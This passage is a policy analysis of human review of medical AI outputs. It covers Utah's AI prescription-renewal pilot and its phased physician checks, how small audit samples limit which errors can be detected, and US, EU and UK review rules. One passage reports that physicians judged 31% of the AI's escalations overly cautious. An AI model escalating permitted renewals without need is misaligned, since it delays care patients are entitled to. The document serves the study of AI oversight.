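|---|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted notes at Davis | 356 | 4.7% | 1 in 120 |
| ChatEHR summaries at Stanford | 719 | about 10% | 1 in 240 |
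| Visits at Penda | 5,666 | 14% | 1 in 1,900 |

Penda's share was only about 1.4 times Stanford's, but its sample could rule out errors about eight times as rare. These limits assume that the checker would recognise the error, so the real limits are higher.

Review intervals also seem to be based more on habit than on calculation. In the interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an informatics chief at a large academic hospital said that nobody there had monitored AI about five years earlier. The hospital's first plan was to "just check it once a year at least for right now." Another informatics specialist described looking at a tool's performance "at some time point down the road." IHI reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. It urges them to set a review schedule and thresholds for reconsidering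 a tool, but suggests no figures for either.

Guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommends lighter monitoring for lower-risk uses so that audits don't cancel out the time AI saves. That is a reasonable concern, but a department that bases its sample size on workload should still calculate which errors the sample could miss.

In Stanford's search for surgical infections, a trained reviewer judges whether flagged patients had an infection, and the team aims for about 10% of flags to be correct. It accepts many false alarms in order to miss fewer infections. The target is for positive predictive value, which doesn't measure how many infections the system missed.

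Dolin and colleagues propose separate statistical tests for a change in the patients and a decline in the AI's performance. A hospital would have to decide how large a decline it wants to detect and how many false alarms it will accept, and those choices would determine the sample size. For example, reviewers must check about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000, whether the system produces 100,000 outputs or a million. Utah's prescription pilot instead set its review rate at 5% to 10% of renewals each month, so how rare an error it can detect depends on how many prescriptions the system renews.

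## What did Utah's AI prescription pilot require, and what could its reviews detect?

Utah set its review rates in a contract before the AI system renewed any prescriptions. State law normally lets only licensed clinicians authorise a renewal, but a 2024 law allows Utah's AI policy office to suspend such rules while a company tests a product. The contract with Doctronic, a telehealth company, is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, but the office, the company and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed it in October 2025. The system went live in January 2026.

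A patient verifies their identity and photographs the label or bottle of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The system checks the photograph against Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. If it finds no problem, it recommends renewal; otherwise, it escalates the case to a physician. It may renew only drugs on its formulary, a list of about 190 common medicines that excludes controlled substances.

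### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

In the first two phases, physicians assess whether the decision was appropriate, whether the system took an accurate medication history, and how well it checked for symptoms and drug interactions. Pharmacists can refer any AI renewal to a Doctronic physician. An AI judge also reads every conversation, but the agreement does not require anyone to measure how many errors the judge misses.

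The agreement sets no numerical targets for its benchmarks. In phase one, the benchmarks are the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, the rate at which physicians agree with it, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. A dangerous system could do very well on the approval and pharmacy measures.

The agreement also doesn't require the 5–10% reviewed in phase three to be a random sample, although state officials later described it as one, so a company could review mostly easy cases. The quarterly analysis wouldn't catch the wrong renewals such a review missed, because it covers escalated cases, which the AI declined to renew.

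HLTH (2026) and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* both describe phase two as a 10% sample, which differs from the contract. A 10% sample would be a much weaker check, because physicians would review only about 100 of the 1,000 patients' renewals. If they found no errors, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, instead of 0.3%.

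Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The signed contract set the number at 250 patients in total, but the state has since switched to counting by group. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has given its approval.

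Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) had reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot's original term ended in October 2026. The office's published answers say it would have to decide whether to continue the pilot, and they mention neither an extension nor a start to phase two. All the published results therefore come from a period when a physician checked every renewal.

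### The May 2026 results

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewing those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered renewal appropriate.

The AI escalated the other 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of these escalations and considered 31% overly cautious, according to Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), which reproduces part of the state's data sheet.

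The published percentages are hard to interpret without the number of cases. If they covered 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval for the first physician's agreement rate would be 86% to 94%. Both physicians would have wanted more information in only about five cases.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, judging their employer's product, and one of the benchmarks in the pilot agreement was a high rate of physicians agreeing with the AI. Their verdicts could still be correct. The state has started an independent evaluation, but no findings are public.

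### How the second physician raised the figure

For every 1,000 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician approved 910 and wanted more information on 90. The second physician approved about 60 of those 90, which brought the total to 970. Nobody reviewed the other 910 again, so the second physician could only raise the number of approvals.

A second physician would probably have objected to some of the 910 as well. If the two physicians were equally strict and judged independently, each would object to about as many renewals that the other approved. The second would therefore have wanted more information on about 60 of the 910, and both would have approved only 850. The same physicians could then have produced three different figures:

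| Rule for counting a renewal as appropriate | Share of AI recommendations |
|---|---|
| Both physicians approve | about 85% (estimated) |
| The first physician approves | 91% |
| Either physician approves | 97% |

The 97% means that two physicians rarely both thought the AI had gathered too little information, but it comes from the most lenient of the three rules. Before release, when a missed error could reach a patient, it makes more sense to stop an output if either reader objects than to release it if either one approves.

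The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is consistent with the estimate above, which implies that two physicians would give the same verdict on about 88% of the AI's recommendations. But two physicians who each approved 91% at random would agree on 84%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.27. The rate at which clinicians agree with each other is therefore a low standard for the AI to meet here.

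The results also allow a rough estimate of how many doubtful cases the AI recognised. This table shows what they imply for 1,000 requests, using the first physician's verdict as the reference label:

| | Physician wanted more information | Physician considered renewal appropriate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escalated the case | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| AI recommended renewal | 65 | 655 | 720 |
| Total | 258 | 742 | 1,000 |

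By this measure the AI escalated 193 of the 258 cases that needed more information and missed 65, a sensitivity of 75%. If a miss counts only when both physicians wanted more information, the number of misses falls to about 22 and the sensitivity rises to 90%. The AI's decisions are the same in both calculations, but only the cases that counted against it got a second reading.

State officials welcomed the AI's caution and were in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help some of the 87 patients whose cases the AI escalated unnecessarily, but it could also add to the 65 renewals that a physician wanted to hold back.

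### What a run of safe cases could rule out

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had also graded the cases where its system and the physicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk."

By the rule of three, finding no serious errors in 250 independent cases is compatible with a true serious-error rate of up to about 1.2%. For 1,000 cases, the limit is about 0.3%. If the physicians caught only a third of serious errors, as in the experiment with AI-drafted patient messages, the limits would triple to about 3.6% and 0.9%.

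If the true rate were 1.2%, about 12 of every 1,000 renewals in phase two would be dangerous and would go to pharmacies before a physician reviewed them. The reviewer could still call the patient, and state officials have said these reviews must take place soon after the prescription. Whether the call came in time would depend on the drug and how quickly the patient collected it.

Repeat patients also reduce the amount of independent evidence. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, described repeat use as "off the charts", with many people returning almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Renewals for the same patient share a medical history, so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 independent cases.

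The original rule was weakest for individual drugs. With about 190 drugs on the formulary, 250 patients would provide only one or two reviews per drug on average, and some drugs might get none. The newer rule is a clear improvement. The formulary has at least nine drug classes, and if the office's groups match them, phase one would cover at least 2,250 prescriptions, with 250 required even for a small but risky class such as blood thinners. Each group's error rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

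Some dangers are easier to find by reading the drug list than by reviewing renewals. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards objected to flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the state removed it from the list. Flecainide renewals would probably have been so rare in phase one that reviewers could have missed even a substantial risk.

Phase three reviews would add information about rare errors slowly. If the system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% review would take 30 months to reach 2,995 cases, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals. A 5% review would take 60 months. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

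The agreement also provides for regular updates to the system's guidelines and safety settings, but doesn't require a return to full review after an update, even though updates can change the error rate. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned of a related problem she calls scope creep. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, she argues that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to make significant changes without the same scrutiny.

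### Harms that the records do not show

A physician who reviews a renewal sees what the AI gathered, mainly the patient's answers and the dispensing record. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) notes that a dispensing record lacks kidney tests, which matter for metformin, and blood pressure readings. The record may also show a prescription as active after a hospital has stopped the drug. A patient who takes an antidepressant may not mention a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder.

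Even two physicians will therefore have trouble finding a missed laboratory test if the patient wrongly says it was done. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a similar objection that when a patient asks for more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, a pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure but the AI can't.

The office considered making access to the patient's health record a condition of renewal but decided against it. The requirement would have excluded many people, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason when they decline.

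The office also argued that a full record would add little safety because the formulary already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it undercut that argument in the same memorandum by proposing laboratory checks, sensible in themselves, for several drugs that were on the formulary. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would need current results on file, and those taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

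Reviewers cannot detect side effects that appear after their review. If a patient's potassium fell dangerously in the second month of a 90-day renewal, a physician who reviewed the decision in the first week would have found no sign of it. The system asks about side effects at the next renewal, but only if the patient returns, and a patient who has been hospitalized may not.

Doctronic must tell the state about any adverse outcome it becomes aware of. The agreement also provides for an annual review of clinical outcomes but doesn't specify how the company would learn about those outcomes. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the patient's own doctor gets no alert about a renewal, so the doctor who treats a side effect may not connect it with the pilot.

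Calling a random sample of patients after 90 days would help detect harms. If everyone answered, 300 calls would give the company a 95% chance of reaching at least one patient affected by a harm that occurs in one in 100 patients. Someone would still have to work out whether the drug caused the harm and whether a careful physician would also have renewed the prescription.

### The medical board, the physicians and the state

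The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately in its letter of 20 April 2026, which 11 of its 14 members signed. The board warned that patients who keep refilling medicines without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. Its chair, Alan Smith, later told the Associated Press (2026) that he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed after six months.

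The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that practising medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals, and the two sides have since set up a working group.

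That reply is reasonable for phase one if the physicians' checks are effective, but it doesn't address the board's objection to renewals without a physician, which phase two would allow. Each month of full review also provides much more evidence about how the AI performs with a physician checking it than about what would happen to patients without that check.

In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It wanted evaluators to find out whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, wrongly approves or refuses refills, or treats some groups of patients worse than others. The college also warned of automation bias, which would inflate agreement rates. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous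 renewals until there was independently validated evidence of safety.

Little of that evidence exists yet. Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. That study tested the AI's plans for treating new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still right for a patient. The company planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in 2026.

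The state's strongest argument is the comparison with ordinary care, in which, according to the office's memorandum, covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review and Utah pharmacists may dispense some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval. An AI system that is less safe than a careful physician could still be safer than a hurried one. Patients may also be harmed when they run out of a drug they need.

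The pilot can't settle this because it has no comparison group. The state could ask independent physicians to assess a random mix of AI renewals and ordinary ones without knowing which was which. They would need each patient's full health record because they would also be testing whether the AI failed to collect information that mattered.

### Legion Health and the later pilots

Utah approved a narrower refill pilot with Legion Health, a mental health company, in the spring of 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce says it covers only stable patients who already take non-controlled drugs, such as common treatments for anxiety and depression. As in Doctronic's pilot, the AI may not start a drug or change a dose. Legion's AI also may not renew antipsychotics.

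The review terms begin in much the same way, with a physician reviewing the first 250 requests and lighter audits following in stages, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's original contract set its threshold in patients, which is more demanding because one patient can make several requests. But the narrower scope makes each review more informative, because the reviews are spread over fewer drugs. Formularies in Utah's refill pilots range from about 20 drugs to about 200. Spread evenly, 250 reviews would provide 12 or 13 for each drug on the shortest list and only one or two on the longest.

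Legion's agreement also lists hard stops, which are findings that require the AI to hand the case to a clinician. They include suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects and pregnancy. A reviewer can check fairly objectively whether the AI obeyed these rules, so this is a better test than general agreement about whether a renewal was appropriate. It still depends on the patient disclosing the problem.

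The state has set stricter terms for AI systems that diagnose and treat a few conditions, such as mild acne:

| | Doctronic, as signed | Diagnosis and treatment pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | A physician reviews every renewal | Two independent physicians must approve every prescription |
| To advance | 250 patients, with no numerical benchmark | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases |
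| Next stage | Review of every decision afterwards | Weekly reviews afterwards |
| Long term | 5–10% of renewals each month | At least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement |

The 95% threshold does not apply to Doctronic, and whether its results would meet it depends on how approvals are counted. They would pass if either physician's approval were enough (97%) but fail if only the first physician's verdict counted (91%). If both physicians had to approve, as in the newer pilots, the rate would be an estimated 85%.

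The hard-stop condition is also weaker than it sounds, because only patients with one of the listed problems can test it. If 5% of 300 patients have one, the AI has 15 cases to recognise. Even if it recognises all 15, its true miss rate could be as high as 18%. Seeded test cases could provide many more cases without putting patients at risk.

In the newer pilots, a severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and automatically returns the system to full physician review. Doctronic's agreement lets the office end the pilot at any time but does not require this automatic return to full review.

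## Which laws require a person to check an output before it is used?

As of December 2026, several US states require a clinician to review certain AI outputs, such as insurance denials and therapy plans. Utah's licensing rules reserve the decision to renew a prescription for a clinician, so the state had to suspend those rules before software could renew prescriptions. Few other AI outputs need such a waiver. US device law and the European Union's AI Act mostly require only that a professional be able to check or override the system. In England, the health service expects clinicians to check every AI-written note, but this expectation comes from guidance, which has no penalty of its own.

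### Software that clinicians can check for themselves

In the United States, the FDA regulates software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), an exempt product must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors.
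- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A product can meet the last condition even if no clinician ever reviews the basis for its advice, because the condition concerns what the company intends and provides. The FDA recommends that companies explain in plain language what the product is for, what data it needs, and how they developed and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output point out missing or unexpected patient data. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but it does not ask for evidence that clinicians notice wrong advice.

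Companies decide for themselves whether a product qualifies, so the FDA may never see any of this material. A company that decides wrongly may be selling an unauthorised device, and the FDA can send it a warning letter or sue to stop the sales. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reported in June that the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, apparently none of which used generative AI. Any language-model tools clinicians were using then were therefore outside device regulation, tolerated by the FDA, or unlawful.

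### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its current guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January, replacing a stricter version from 2022. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list, or a risk score for a specific disease (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The FDA still considers that a specific output or directive fails the third condition, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate" (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

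Without FDA review, a company can now sell software that recommends one particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It can also sell software that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the risk software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, because the agency considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis for urgent advice.

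The FDA plausibly reasons that automation bias increases when people have too little time to consider other information, but extra time does not eliminate it. In the trial in Pakistan, physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, and those who received some wrong advice still scored much lower.

The change on single recommendations may matter less than it seems. Although a list shows the clinician alternatives, the radiologists in Spitzer's experiment followed wrong lists of diagnoses more often than wrong step-by-step reasoning.

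The new guidance also lets companies give less detail about how their software works and advises them not to overload clinicians with information. Gonzalez and Newberger think this will help companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. But they question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, and note that it made the changes without asking for public comment.

Congress may change the exemption. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Digital Health Screeners Act of 2026*, a draft bill from April 2026, would amend the condition on recommendations. HIT Consultant's *ECRI Urges Congress to Strengthen Regulatory Transparency for Digital Health* (2026) reports that ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, told a House subcommittee that month that decision-support tools must be transparent to prevent automation bias.

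### California's choice between a notice and a review

Two California laws took effect in January 2025. The first, AB 3030, applies to medical facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. The notice must stay visible throughout a video and be included at the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

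Section 1339.75 of the California Health and Safety Code allows a clinic to send patients AI-generated messages about their clinical information without anyone reading them first, as long as each message includes a notice that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a person. The clinic can omit both if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law doesn't define "read and reviewed" or require a record of the review, and the reviewer need not be a physician or know the patient.

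Duane Morris' *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* notes that AB 3030 lists no specific penalties. Physicians who break it can face discipline from their medical board. According to JD Supra's *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI*, licensed clinics and facilities are subject to the state's existing enforcement rules.

The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message, which is useful if the reader catches errors. But a clinic can also drop the notice after a quick skim, and the patient then loses a reason to question the advice. The physicians in Biro's experiment missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and every draft they approved could have gone out without a notice. A clinic could avoid this by keeping the notice on reviewed messages, which the law allows.

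### Insurance denials

The second law, *California SB 1120* (2024), is much stricter. Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. SB 1120 bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. The decision must be made by a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional, who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

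The ban does not mention approvals, although the same provision reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician. Focusing on adverse decisions makes sense for protecting patients from wrongly losing care. The insurer has to involve a clinician in every such decision, so the protection does not depend on a random sample including the wrong ones.

The insurer's letter to the treating provider must name the clinician responsible for the decision. Regulators can inspect the software and fine health plans for violations. A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

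A human decision can still be a formality. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on denials of more than 300,000 software-flagged claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A doctor could hardly consider a patient's history in that time, but California's SB 1120 sets no minimum review time and doesn't require a record of which documents the doctor opened.

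### Other state laws

Texas has the broadest duty to review AI-generated medical records. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners may use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment recommendations only if they review all the records created with it. The review must meet the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and practitioners must tell patients that they use AI. Because the duty applies to diagnostic uses, it may not cover an AI scribe that only writes up the visit.

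Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) describes several other approaches:

- Illinois has since August 2025 let therapists use AI for administrative and supporting work if they take responsibility for its output. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or produce a treatment plan without a licensed professional's review.
- Indiana has since July 2026 barred health insurers from relying on AI alone to downcode a claim, which means paying it at a lower rate than the provider billed. Someone must first review the patient's record. Providers also may not use AI to submit a claim that no provider or other person involved in preparing it has reviewed.
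- Utah will require insurers to disclose their use of AI in reviewing authorisation requests from January 2027. This rule concerns disclosure and does not require a clinician's review.

Arizona's law on insurance denials, in force since mid-2026, more directly addresses the risk that reviewers approve decisions without checking them. A medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Independent judgment is hard to prove, but an insurer could not easily defend approving denials in batches.

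An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers "onerous". Manatt Health saw little sign that the order had slowed the states, which introduced more than 240 health AI bills in the first months of 2026. The White House's policy framework, released in March, also left states room to regulate some uses of AI.

### The EU's ability to intervene

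The EU's AI Act sets its oversight duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI products that are medical devices, or safety components of devices, and that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 14 requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

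- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

A hospital could meet these requirements without anyone reading every output. The Act does require checks of individual results from systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, but not from medical AI. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

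Article 26 requires the deployer, which in medicine is usually the hospital or clinic, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. It does not specify a profession, a number of reviewers or a review rate. The requirement for authority is useful because a junior employee who notices an error may not feel free to overrule a system the hospital has paid for.

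None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but amendments postponed them to 2 August 2028 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

The rules start earlier, on 2 December 2027, for high-risk systems that the Act lists separately, including those for emergency patient triage. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, counts human oversight among the postponed duties for these systems.

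Some products may avoid the duties for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market. The high-risk rules will generally cover these systems only after a significant design change, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

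### AI note-taking in England

NHS England tells clinicians who use an AI scribe to check its notes every time (*Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in May 2026). The check must happen soon enough to allow "a meaningful review", and clinicians must correct any errors before the note enters the patient's record. They are accountable for the note's accuracy. If the scribe has translated the consultation, someone who understands the language may also need to check the translation.

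The guidance suggests that clinicians add a line to each letter saying that an AI scribe helped write it and that a professional has reviewed it. This tells patients more than California's rule, which requires either a notice or a review. But the line is only a clinician's statement that the review took place.

NHS England also suggests wording for patients in which the clinician promises to delete the recording after checking the notes. This protects privacy but makes the review harder to verify, because an auditor looking for omissions would have nothing to compare the note with. A hospital could keep recordings for a random sample of consultations if it told patients and had a lawful reason.

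On 29 July 2026 the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, left many AI scribes unregulated, partly because clinicians review their notes. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that only summarises a conversation for a clinician to review and edit is not a medical device. A scribe is a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it saves notes without review and then orders tests by itself. A simple summarising scribe also becomes a device if the company's marketing claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

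Hospitals could find the official advice confusing. Version 3 of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* was issued the same day and was meant to match the regulator's position, but it still said that summarising with generative AI would probably make a product a medical device.

NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter to hospital boards, states that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving AI-generated information before anyone relies on it for care. It also asks boards to consider automation bias. The guidance has no penalty of its own, but a clinician who signs a wrong note may face professional discipline, and the hospital may face a negligence claim. NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals* also links the check to the duty under data protection law to keep personal data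 accurate.

### Proof and penalties

The table compares what the main rules require of a reviewer, what evidence of review they call for, and the possible consequences of not complying.

| Rule | What a person must do | Who | Evidence of review | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US decision-support exemption | Nothing, but the product must let them check its advice | Health professional using it | None | FDA action if the product does not qualify |
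| California AB 3030 | Review each clinical message, or send it with a notice | Any licensed or certified provider | None specified | Professional discipline or action against the facility |
| California SB 1120 | Decide every denial, delay or modification | Clinician competent in the issue | Letter naming the clinician | Fines; a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime |
| Texas SB 1188 | Review every record created with AI in diagnostic use | Practitioner using the AI | Medical board's record standards | $5,000 to $250,000 per violation |
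| Illinois therapy law | Review and approve AI treatment plans | Licensed professional | None specified | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | People with competence, training and authority | Technical documents and system logs, but no record of each review | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| NHS England guidance | Check every note | Clinician using the scribe | Suggested line in letters | None of its own |

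The large EU fines may lead companies to document their oversight carefully. But a company could have good documentation and a working stop button while hospital staff miss most of the AI's errors.

### What the rules assume about reviewers

None of these rules requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. They are based on the assumption that a qualified person who has the chance to check an output will usually notice an error. The experiments with planted errors give little support for that assumption.

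There are good reasons to require review. A clinician who has just seen the patient may have information the software lacks, and can correct an error before it does harm. Senator Becker, who wrote SB 1120, made a similar argument, quoted by his office, that an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's medical history and needs. Review also lets patients ask a named person to explain a decision, and a review rule can protect them before anyone knows how often a new product fails.

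The EU's more flexible approach lets radiologists concentrate on the findings that would change treatment, because they can override any finding but don't have to check every one. Some imaging products give more than 100 findings per case, and checking each one could take more time than the product saves. But radiologists need some way to tell which findings are likely to be wrong, and the Act leaves the company and the hospital to work that out.

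Relying on review is hardest to justify where review replaces independent testing. In both the US and the UK, expecting a clinician to check the output helps keep a product outside device regulation. The products that depend most on their reviewers may therefore be ones no regulator has examined. At Davis, physicians found potentially serious errors in 5.3% of AI-drafted notes. To bring that below 0.5% in signed notes, reviewers would have to catch the errors in about 91% of those notes.

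British doctors have raised similar objections. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that summarising a conversation with an AI scribe involves judgments about what matters, and that clinicians and hospitals will now bear more responsibility for the scribe's errors. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports complaints that the regulator is relying on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess.

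The loss of independent checking may be smaller than this criticism implies, because earlier NHS guidance required scribe suppliers to register their products in the lowest-risk device class, where companies certify their own products. But manufacturers of registered devices are also legally required to monitor safety after sale, and device law does not require this of suppliers of unregulated scribes.

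Companies can also use review rules to shift blame to the person who missed their product's error. Manatt Health describes a California bill, introduced in 2026, that would stop AI developers and deployers from arguing that they are not liable because a clinician failed to override the AI. Such a rule would give companies a stronger reason to make errors easy to notice.

Regulators could also ask for direct evidence that review works. The FDA already suggests usability tests for some decision-support products, and a company could include wrong recommendations in those tests. If clinicians caught 14 out of 14 independent planted errors, the company could be 95% confident that they catch at least 80% of errors of that kind. If they missed several, the company would have good reason to change the product before relying on clinicians to make it safe.

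## What do regulators expect of human review after release, and do any set a rate?

Device regulators in the United States, the European Union and Great Britain do not tell companies or hospitals what share of an AI system's outputs a person must read after release. They expect post-market monitoring, which means tracking how a product performs once it is on sale, and mostly leave the method to the manufacturer. The FDA came closest to naming human review in August 2026, when its request for comments raised the idea of having independent clinicians periodically check samples of real outputs.

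Current US rules rely on reports of harm. Manufacturers must investigate complaints and tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused within ten working days. These requirements do little to uncover errors that nobody noticed or connected with the software.

### The FDA's discussion paper

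The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, issued on 18 August 2026, contains 26 questions about how to judge these products before and after sale. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change and gives no expectations about evidence. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper is meant to inform future guidance.

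Few existing products would be affected. The Congressional Research Service's June count apparently included no generative AI, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one exception, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Its language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol works underneath. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares companies' FDA submissions, thinks the FDA's discussion paper might not cover AI scribes.

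The FDA would place each function of a product on a grid with two axes. One axis is how independently the function acts:

- It gives information without directing anyone, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
- It directs someone towards an action, such as going to an emergency department.
- It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts entirely by itself.

The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. The FDA would expect more evidence as a function moved up either axis. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, although both are only information. An AI system that prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat by itself would rank below one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

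Companies could not lower a product's rank by adding "talk to your doctor" to its advice. Products for patients might rank higher than the same products for clinicians, because patients usually can't check the output. The FDA would also consider how a long conversation might develop, since a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction.

### Testing before sale

According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA acknowledges that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large" to make it practical to test a chatbot on every kind of question a patient might ask. The agency instead suggests a process like medical licensing, with standard tests, then supervised practice, then periodic reassessment.

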